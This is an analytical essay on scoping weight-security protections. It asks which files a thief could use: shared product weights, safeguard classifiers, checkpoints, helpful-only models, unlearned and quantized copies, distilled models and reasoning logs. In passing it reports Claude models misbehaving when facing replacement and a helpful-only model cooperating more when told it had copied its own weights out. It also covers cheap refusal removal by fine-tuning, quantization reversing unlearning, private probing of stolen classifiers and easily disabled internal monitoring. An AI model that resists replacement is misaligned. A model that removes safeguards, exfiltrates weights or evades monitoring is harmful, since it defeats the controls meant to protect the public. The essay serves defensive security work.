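A company's products do not always correspond to the files a thief could steal. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the first only to vetted partners who defend important software and the second for general use. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model and states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5. The main difference is that Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own applications send these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

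The two products need different safety arguments. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relies heavily on choosing trustworthy partners, and for Fable 5 on classifiers that work against any user. Neither protection applies to a thief who has the weights. Both arguments therefore depend on keeping the same weights file secret, which a developer that lists its assets by product could easily miss. It might protect the general product's servers less strictly than the restricted product's, although a thief could take the same model from either.

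Restricting a product to a few partners also does little to limit the number of copies of its weights if a public product uses the same weights. A public product needs many machines, and each group of machines that runs it needs a copy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, relays Anthropic's concern that opportunities for attack grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. The general release may therefore expose the restricted model more than the restricted release does.

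For the inclusion test, the developer and the reviewer also have to use a model's scores without safeguards, because scores with safeguards describe what a customer can get. On cyber tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers sent the requests to Opus 4.8. Without those safeguards, the same weights scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits. The developer then has to allow for whatever a thief could add by further training.

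Anthropic kept this arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

### Artifacts that hold up the safeguards

A thief could not turn a misuse classifier into a system that helps anyone make a weapon, so the classifier's weights fail the first condition. But the safety argument for a product like Fable 5 depends on that classifier, and stealing the classifier weakens that argument.

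Testers usually reach a classifier through the developer's service, where each attempt takes time and the developer can watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Anthropic ran its public challenge under similar conditions when it measured the effort needed to get past its classifiers. Someone with a private copy could study a classifier for as long as they liked. They might then need much less effort than the tests measured, and the developer would not see the failed attempts that normally give warning.

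The inclusion test therefore needs an extension for safeguard components. Such a component is in scope if a thief who has it could get help at level T through the developer's own service for at most B, and could not do so without it. The comparison now includes the developer's service because these components are meant to protect it.

Some security engineers would say that a good defence should still work when attackers know all about it, and that a classifier that has to be hidden is a weak one. A developer can test whether its classifier has to be hidden by giving its red team a full copy. If the red team still can't defeat the safeguards within B, the classifier can stay off the list. If the red team has only ever attacked the safeguards through the service, the evidence depends on the classifier staying secret, so the classifier belongs on the list.

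A stolen classifier is less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can replace the classifier on its own servers once it discovers the theft.

The same extension covers records of weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's internal monitoring could be disabled in simple ways, but the public version omits the details to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

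Credentials can qualify too, if they let a user past the account checks or filters. The same commentary describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

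Unauthorised or mistaken changes to safeguard components can matter as much as theft. From May 2025 until April 2026, a single setting switched off one of the main safeguards, the classifiers that block dangerous biology, for all of Anthropic's human-feedback vendors. In that time, about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. For each safeguard component, the list should therefore specify whether the developer needs to prevent copying, changes or both.

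## Checkpoints, models without safety training and other versions kept inside the developer

Most of the weight files a developer holds never reach a customer. Some come from unfinished training runs, others exist only for tests, and the oldest belong to products the company has withdrawn. Under the inclusion test, a file is in scope if a thief has the resources to train it further until it has the dangerous ability T, but not the resources to reach T from public material.

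### Checkpoints and base models

Developers save checkpoints during pretraining so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. Researchers also use them to follow a run's progress and to test later stages of training on an unfinished model. A full checkpoint usually includes the state of the training algorithm as well as the weights, so that someone can resume the run where it stopped. The released weights don't include that state. Unlike a pretraining checkpoint, the released model has also been trained to refuse some requests.

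A thief who takes a checkpoint has to supply the rest of the training. Suppose that pretraining costs P in total and that the developer saved the checkpoint after spending a fraction f of that. The thief could finish the model for

(1 − f)P + R

where R is the cost of whatever later training the model needs to reach T. A thief with budget B can afford this if

f ≥ 1 − (B − R)/P

If P is $200 million and R is $2 million, a thief with $10 million could finish only checkpoints from the last 4% of pretraining, and a thief with $50 million could finish those from the last 24%. Checkpoints come into scope no later than this, unless public models offer a cheaper way to reach T. They may come into scope much earlier if the finished model is far more capable than T requires, because the thief could then skip the rest of pretraining and go straight to post-training.

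Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards outputs that pass a check. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in training RL works. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints saved during training. At 4 billion tokens, 8% of the total, RL raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems that the model solved on its first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone improved a checkpoint as much as the standard sequence of training on worked solutions and then applying RL.

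The results were weaker on competition problems. Quadrupling the model's size did not increase the gains from RL, but pretraining on another 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text did. A checkpoint's value to a thief therefore depends partly on whether the training run has already covered enough text about the dangerous subject.

Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what a base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions. The RL versions did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did. When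 the researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25, which suggests that lucky guesses explain little of the result.

Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. This helps a thief who can easily check answers. A program can test whether a software exploit works, so a thief could let a base model try hundreds of times and keep whatever succeeds. But checking a step in growing a pathogen takes laboratory work, so a weapon-maker needs a model that is usually right the first time, and post-training matters more for that use.

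Later work found that RL can extend a model's abilities under the right conditions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers identified problems at the edge of a base model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied RL. Scores rose whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 256. The controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggest why results differ. RL raised scores most, by more than 22 percentage points within 128 attempts, when pretraining had included a small amount of difficult material, and it helped little when pretraining had already covered that material well.

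Mid-training is the stage between pretraining and RL, when developers train the model further on selected text such as mathematics, code and science. A thief would usually prefer a checkpoint from after this stage to one from before it. In *PRISM* (2026), mid-training and RL together raised the average score on six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42, with mid-training contributing 14 to 18 points and RL another 8 to 12. RL without mid-training was much less effective and left most models near zero on a hard mathematics competition. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), mid-training can supply missing skills, which RL then combines and strengthens.

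Most of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and post-training may add far more to a leading model's ability to hack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% on a hacking test, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% before Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking skills. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the models' similar size that they share a base and differ mainly in post-training, which included much more RL for the new model. If that is right, post-training accounts for most of the difference in scores, and someone who stole only the base would have had to reproduce that post-training.

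The base model comes closer to the finished product in factual knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. If T is mainly knowledge, as with some kinds of help with biology, a base model may need little beyond training to answer questions. If T is the ability to carry out a long attack without human help, R could be large.

A checkpoint passes the inclusion test once the further training that B can buy would bring it to T. No general percentage of pretraining marks that point, so the developer has to find it by experiment. It can take a few checkpoints from different stages, give each the post-training that a thief could afford, and test the results on the dangerous task. Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's success rate over many attempts before RL roughly predicted its score afterwards, so measuring that rate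 is a cheaper way to choose which checkpoints to try. They also found that RL on some early checkpoints succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so one failed attempt is weak grounds for leaving a checkpoint off the list.

Checkpoints from the end of a training run need no such test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did all their testing of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in ability to the finished model. A thief could also use a near-final checkpoint in place of the finished model.

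### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is usually a production model that the developer has trained a little further so that it stops refusing. Anthropic makes one whenever it tests a production model. Its staff use these variants to measure dangerous abilities, to produce training data for classifiers, and to simulate users with dangerous expertise in automated tests. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte have also queried helpful-only versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber protections. Such testers need access to the model but not necessarily a copy of its weights.

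The helpful-only model is arguably the most dangerous file a developer has. A thief can use it as soon as it is loaded, and the developer has already tested whether it cooperates. Anthropic found that its reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus 4.6 almost never refused, even when instructed to refuse. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. This version was also significantly more cooperative than the original when told it had already copied its own weights out of the company.

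Such a file can help substantially. In an earlier trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every participant still made critical errors.

But a thief who has the released weights can remove the refusals cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, and the first BadLlama paper reported doing this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Developers have since tried to make safeguards that survive tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

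O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks that fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, far more than removing refusals usually takes. Each attack needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the same attack on a model that large would cost around $40,000. The thief would also need many chips working together and someone who knew how to run them, but a group able to steal weights from a leading developer could probably arrange both.

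OpenAI studied a better-funded attacker before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good RL infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a difficult science benchmark. They then tried to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

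Removing the refusals greatly changed some results. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one test of long written answers about biology because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the human experts' baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The expensive part of the attack therefore added less than one might expect from the budget, perhaps because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL.

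Under the inclusion test, the released weights and the helpful-only weights differ by the cost of removing refusals. If that cost is $40,000, the choice of file matters only to a thief who can afford T with the helpful-only weights but cannot afford another $40,000. The helpful-only file also saves the thief some time, removes the need for a skilled engineer, and avoids the risk that clumsy training will damage the model's abilities. These advantages are small for a capable group and matter most if the thief has little expertise or is an employee who copies the file on impulse.

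A developer should therefore protect the two files equally. Guarding the helpful-only model more strictly than the released weights would gain little, because a capable thief could take the released weights instead. Guarding it less strictly, on the grounds that it is only a research tool, would be worse. Anthropic gives every derivative of a model the same protection level as the original, a point that the wording of the ASL-3 standard leaves open.

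A version that the developer has trained to be as dangerous as possible can save a thief much more work. OpenAI made such versions of gpt-oss and is not releasing them, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A thief who took one would benefit from OpenAI's training software and from specialist data that, as Wallace and colleagues note, a novice probably could not assemble. OpenAI concluded that even these versions did not reach its "High" threshold, so they would be out of scope for a safety case that set T there. If the same training brought a closed model to T, the resulting file could be in scope for thieves who could not reach T from the released weights.

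### Models trained on filtered data

Training a model to refuse requests leaves its underlying abilities in place and is easy to undo, so a version with this training is nearly as useful to a thief as one without it. Versions trained on different data can differ in what they know, which is harder to change than whether they refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but scored no better than chance on one kind of test about biological threats. Even training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, to restore the missing knowledge, did not undo the effect of the filtering.

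In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had removed some training data to limit dangerous abilities, which had somewhat lowered Claude Opus 4.6's performance in biology. It added that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly use fine-tuning to "effectively undo this removal".

The two positions are compatible because they concern different attackers. O'Brien and colleagues showed resistance to an attack that cost about $100 in computing. A thief with a million dollars could do vastly more training on a much more capable model, which may learn faster from the same text. The thief would probably run short of good data before money, since the experiment already trained on its whole collection of about 24,000 documents twice. The filtered models could also use dangerous information they had not learned if someone supplied it with the question, and none of the defences O'Brien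 and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The developer's filter can make the thief's work easier, because it picks out the documents about the dangerous subject that someone would need to restore the knowledge. If the developer stores those documents together, it should test the collection in combination with the weights.

Reducing a model's biology training data without removing it may do little to limit the model's biology capabilities. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way, after training both to stop refusing. They saw no substantial difference in biology. A developer with two such versions would need further evidence to treat the one with less biology data as the safer file.

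Where filtering does work, which files are safer depends on when the developer applies it. If the text never entered pretraining, every checkpoint and later version lacks the knowledge, including the helpful-only model. If the developer filters only later training data, or trains the knowledge out afterwards, the earlier checkpoints may still contain it. The developer may also have trained an unfiltered model for comparison, as O'Brien and colleagues did. That model could be in scope even if the released one is not, and it would then need the stricter protection that a helpful-only model seldom requires.

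For example, Constantin reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, and that the model's hacking score fell from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above the previous model's 33%. If Moonshot kept the version that scored 90.5%, it has a private file that is somewhat better at hacking than the public one. If T were set between the two scores, the private file would be in scope for any thief who could not afford to restore the lost skill in the public version.

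The smaller effect on hacking may be due partly to the subject and not only to the filter. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. A developer that filters out hacking material should therefore expect that both the filtered and unfiltered versions will belong on the list more often than in biology.

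### Models that the developer uses but does not release

In February 2026, Anthropic could say that none of its internal-only models was more capable than its best product. Those models produced training data, scored outputs during RL, or served as subjects for research. By August this had changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff were using both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of "many different exploratory versions" trained as part of ordinary research.

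The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), relays figures from Anthropic's August report. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic called the improvement noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

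For a danger that Mythos 5 already poses, stealing Model 2 would give a thief little more than stealing the Mythos 5 weights would. The theft matters more for a threshold that Mythos 5 may narrowly miss, such as the one for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), because a slightly stronger model could reach it. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If a developer can't tell from its tests whether a model reaches T, it should put the model on the list.

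A developer that lists its files by product would leave out Model 2, even though it is used heavily inside the company. Its weights have to run on enough machines to serve the staff, so they may be nearly as exposed as a product's. The smaller exploratory versions should be assessed in the same way. thezvi describes another of them, Model 1, as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, though Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. A thief might find it just as useful as the models the company does use.

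### Retired models

A company may keep a model's weights in storage for years after it stops offering the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also noted that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

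Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations*. Retired weights may therefore return to servers after years in storage.

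A thief can usually do nothing with a retired model that they couldn't do with its successor, and many retired models fail the inclusion test. Anthropic placed Opus 3 under ASL-2 and believes models in this tier would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access. If so, Opus 3 fails the first condition, because a thief could not use it to reach T at modest cost. Other retired models will fail the second condition once a public model comfortably reaches T.

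Retired models still need strong protection if they were dangerous enough to need it before and no public model has yet matched them on the relevant task. Retirement does not make their weights less useful to a thief. Model 2 will probably join this group eventually. Its heavy use inside the company appears to bring it under the preservation promise, so Anthropic can expect to hold its weights long after staff have moved to a better model.

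## Quantized, compressed and distilled copies

Developers make smaller versions of their models because these need fewer chips and cost less to run. Quantization stores the same weights less precisely, while distillation trains a new, usually smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. A quantized copy nearly always belongs on the list if the original does, because the two are so similar. A distilled model needs its own tests. Since a model's saved outputs can be used for distillation, a developer may have to protect them too.

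### How quantization works

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16. To quantize a model, software rounds every weight to the nearest value that the smaller format can express. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula for a group of weights w:

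Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the step between neighbouring values. The software works through the model as follows:

1. It splits the weights into groups and finds the largest weight in each group, ignoring minus signs.
2. It divides that weight by 2^(N−1) to get the group's step.
3. It divides every weight in the group by the step and rounds the result to a whole number.
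4. It stores the whole numbers, plus the step once for the whole group. When the model runs, it multiplies them to get approximate weights back.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. (Real weights are much smaller.) At 4 bits the step is 25. A weight of 60 is 2.4 steps, so the software stores 2 and the model uses 50. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56, and the model uses about 59.4 for the same weight.

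More careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most damage, then reduce those errors. Some developers also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. This makes the model faster but does not change the file size. Pruning, another kind of compression, removes the weights that contribute least.

### How large the files are

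The table gives approximate sizes for a model with one trillion parameters.

| Contents of the file | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Checkpoint with training state | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 14 TB |

The last row assumes the developer uses Adam, a common training algorithm. The checkpoint then holds the 16-bit weights (2 bytes), a more precise copy of them for making small updates (4 bytes), and two running averages that set the size of each update (4 bytes each). Other algorithms need less. A real 4-bit file also contains the steps, so it is slightly larger than the table shows. One 16-bit step for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, making the file about 0.56 TB.

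A thief who wants to run the model does not need the training state. They could take just the 2 TB of weights from the checkpoint, or quantize those weights to 4 bits inside the developer's network and take 0.5 TB. Simple rounding requires no training and little skill. Even a developer that has never made a 4-bit copy should therefore assume that a thief could make one, and account for this in any limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper on compression and weight theft that a thief can compress weights further than a developer would, because the thief can tolerate slow decompression.

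Quantization also makes a stolen model cheaper to run. On chips with 80 GB of memory each, the 16-bit weights would fill 25 chips and the 4-bit weights would fit on seven, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running. A thief who steals the 16-bit file can get the same saving by quantizing it, so the two files are worth about the same to anyone who can do that.

### How much ability survives

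*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested quantized versions of several reasoning models and described quantization as lossless with 8 bits for both weights and activations, or with 4 bits for weights and 16 for activations. At other settings the damage varied with the task and the model, and it was worst on difficult problems and in models trained with RL. Some caution about the word "lossless" is therefore warranted, since leading models have had a great deal of RL and a safety case is usually about difficult tasks.

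Zhang and colleagues measured clear losses at 4 bits. They asked questions about related material to two models, one trained on news articles and the other on novels. The news model scored 55.2 at full precision, 54.1 at 8 bits and 48.2 at 4 bits. The novels model scored 66.9, 65.7 and 50.5. Rounding to 8 bits therefore lowered the scores by about 2%, while rounding to 4 bits lowered them by 13% for the news model and about a quarter for the novels model. These scores come from the simplest rounding method and measure recall of particular facts, which may suffer more than reasoning does.

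Quality usually collapses somewhere below 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues left 2-bit models out of their experiments because earlier work had found them far worse than the originals. The exact point depends on the model and the method, so a developer has to test a 2-bit or 3-bit copy before leaving it off the list.

A thief may be able to recover some of the ability lost to quantization. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandoned it. Quantization most affected the model's choice of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of thought. A thief who can check answers automatically, as with software exploits, could test the intermediate answers as well as the final one.

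Performance on long tasks is harder to predict because a small loss of reliability at each step can add up to a large one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 13%. An agent that corrects its mistakes will do better, but a developer still can't infer from a small loss on short questions that the loss on a long cyberattack will also be small.

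Some developers now avoid most of the loss by training the model with the rounding already in place, so that the other weights adjust to it. OpenAI released gpt-oss with more than 90% of its weights at slightly over 4 bits each, and the larger version, with 117 billion parameters, takes up about 65 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has about one trillion parameters and takes up roughly 600 GB. Moonshot ran its published tests on the 4-bit model and reported that the model could use software tools 200 to 300 times in a row. For models like these, the small file is the original, and although the developer may still hold more precise weights from training, a thief would gain little by looking for them.

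A 4-bit copy belongs on the list of protected files whenever the 16-bit weights do, unless tests on the dangerous task show otherwise. People ran the quantized Mistral model that leaked in 2024 without the full-precision file.

### When quantization restores unlearned knowledge

A compressed copy can be more dangerous than the model it came from. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model forget particular material while keeping its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits brought back most of the material it had been trained to forget.

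Researchers used six unlearning methods to try to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a penalty for damaging the model's other knowledge. With those four, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After 4-bit quantization, they retained 83%. One model's score for reproducing passages from the novels fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning, then rose to 75.6 after quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. The quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ, which the researchers tried on the news articles, had much the same effect as simple rounding.

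This happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, since larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. In the example with a step of 25, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so quantization cancels the change. At 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives.

One of the methods without a penalty left nothing for quantization to restore, but the model also could no longer answer questions about anything else in the test. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes to only the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted text. With this approach, one model scored about 16 for reproducing the novels both before and after quantization. Another model lost nearly all its score on general tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. The results depend heavily on the settings.

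Removing the text before training worked better in this respect. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits for reproducing them. Rounding the weights can't restore knowledge the model never had, which is another reason to trust data filtering more than unlearning.

The experiments used news and novels, so the results might not hold for knowledge about weapons. Even so, a developer that relies on unlearning should measure the dangerous ability at every precision a thief might use. It should also consider the unlearned 16-bit file as dangerous as its 4-bit copy, because a thief can make the copy for almost nothing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ordinarily exempts quantized versions of models below the High threshold from extra safety measures, but a 4-bit copy should not get that exemption if the original model stayed below the threshold only because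 of unlearning.

Rounding might also cancel other small changes made late in training, possibly including some refusal training. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but it would hardly change the list, since a thief can easily remove refusals anyway.

### The developer's own distilled models

To distill a model, a developer collects a set of prompts, has a strong model (the teacher) answer them, and trains another model (the student) to give similar answers. Leading developers routinely make smaller and cheaper products this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it learns from and how much computing power is available to train it.

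Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it learned from contained little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that the distilled model picks up general reasoning, which improves its performance on almost everything. A developer therefore can't leave a distilled model off the list of files to protect just because it was trained on harmless answers. The developer has to test the model on the task that T describes, after removing its refusals and giving it whatever further training a thief could afford.

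If a small student passes that test, it may be the easiest dangerous file to steal and use. A student with 30 billion parameters takes 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick, and it can run on a single high-end chip. If the student falls well short of T even after further training, the developer can leave it off the list and protect it less strictly than the teacher.

Anthropic already gives some weaker models less protection. In its February risk report, it described Claude Sonnet 4 as its most capable model under ASL-2, and as noticeably weaker than Opus 4.6 in biology and chemistry. In a case from May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the US had used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, another weaker model, for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models. The company estimated that Claude had mostly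 given clerical help with analysing data and designing the study. This supports the lower protection for these models, although the estimate is Anthropic's own and the researcher did not have the weights to train further.

### Copies made through the public service

Competitors can distill a model without stealing any files. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic detected that campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

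By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable. It gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned mainly to another American company's leading model.

The accused companies are Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic relies heavily on its own account records to identify them. Timewell.jp reported that Moonshot denied distillation in July, that China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and that three American security agencies had named six companies in a joint advisory. OpenAI has also described a campaign against its own models, so there is little doubt that distillation happens, though some of the details are uncertain.

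If GLM-5.3 gained some of its hacking ability through distillation, then distillation has already lowered C(0), the cost of reaching T from public material alone, for some kinds of hacking, and so has changed what belongs on other developers' lists.

A list of protected files cannot cover distillation through the public service, because the company sends the outputs to users as its product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the people involved did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. They got what they wanted by interacting with the models, so better protection for stored files would not have stopped them.

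The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that outsiders can't collect enough outputs to train a model that reaches T. Evidence for this claim would come from account checks, systems that detect coordinated use, and limits on how much of a model's reasoning customers can see. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it meets two criteria:

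- The attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts.
- Training on them produces a real improvement in agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges. Counts of exchanges and transcripts are not directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges, but a large percentage reduction does not by itself bring a campaign below the first criterion. The developer would also have to show that the remaining data is of little use for training.

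Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who used Claude through intermediaries that logged and sold their conversations. A developer can try to block such resellers, but it can't protect logs it doesn't hold.

### Stored transcripts and reasoning logs

The developer's own logs can hold far more than 10,000 transcripts. In 2026, for example, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack, which thezvi quotes, refers to the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts". Stealing a database of transcripts to train another model would fit that description, just as collecting them through false accounts would.

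Under the inclusion test, a collection of transcripts is in scope if a thief with budget B could reach T by training a public model on it, but could not reach T within that budget using public material alone. As with weights, the comparison leaves out the developer's service.

Logs are most likely to qualify if a customer could not produce them. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI also withholds its models' full reasoning. If the developer keeps the full text internally, a thief who reaches the logs gets better training material than any customer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models learned coding and defensive security work. Students trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some RL.

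The difference may shrink with more training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that approximate reasoning can improve a student model as much as the full hidden reasoning if the student is then trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Logs that contain only summaries therefore also need protection if a thief can afford to run RL.

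O'Shei objects to treating reasoning like proprietary weights, because customers pay for it and need to see it to notice when an AI agent goes wrong. This is a fair objection to hiding reasoning from customers, but not to protecting the developer's stored copies from theft. A company could show customers more of the reasoning and still guard its own collection, although a thief would then get less new material from stealing it.

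Logs from restricted models also matter because stored transcripts might be the best substitute for the weights for a competitor without access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April could have made their own transcripts, and thezvi considers distillation the most worrying use they might have made of the key. Helpful-only models' answers to dangerous questions, which developers use to train classifiers, are also sensitive because they could help a thief train a student model and might be dangerous to read.

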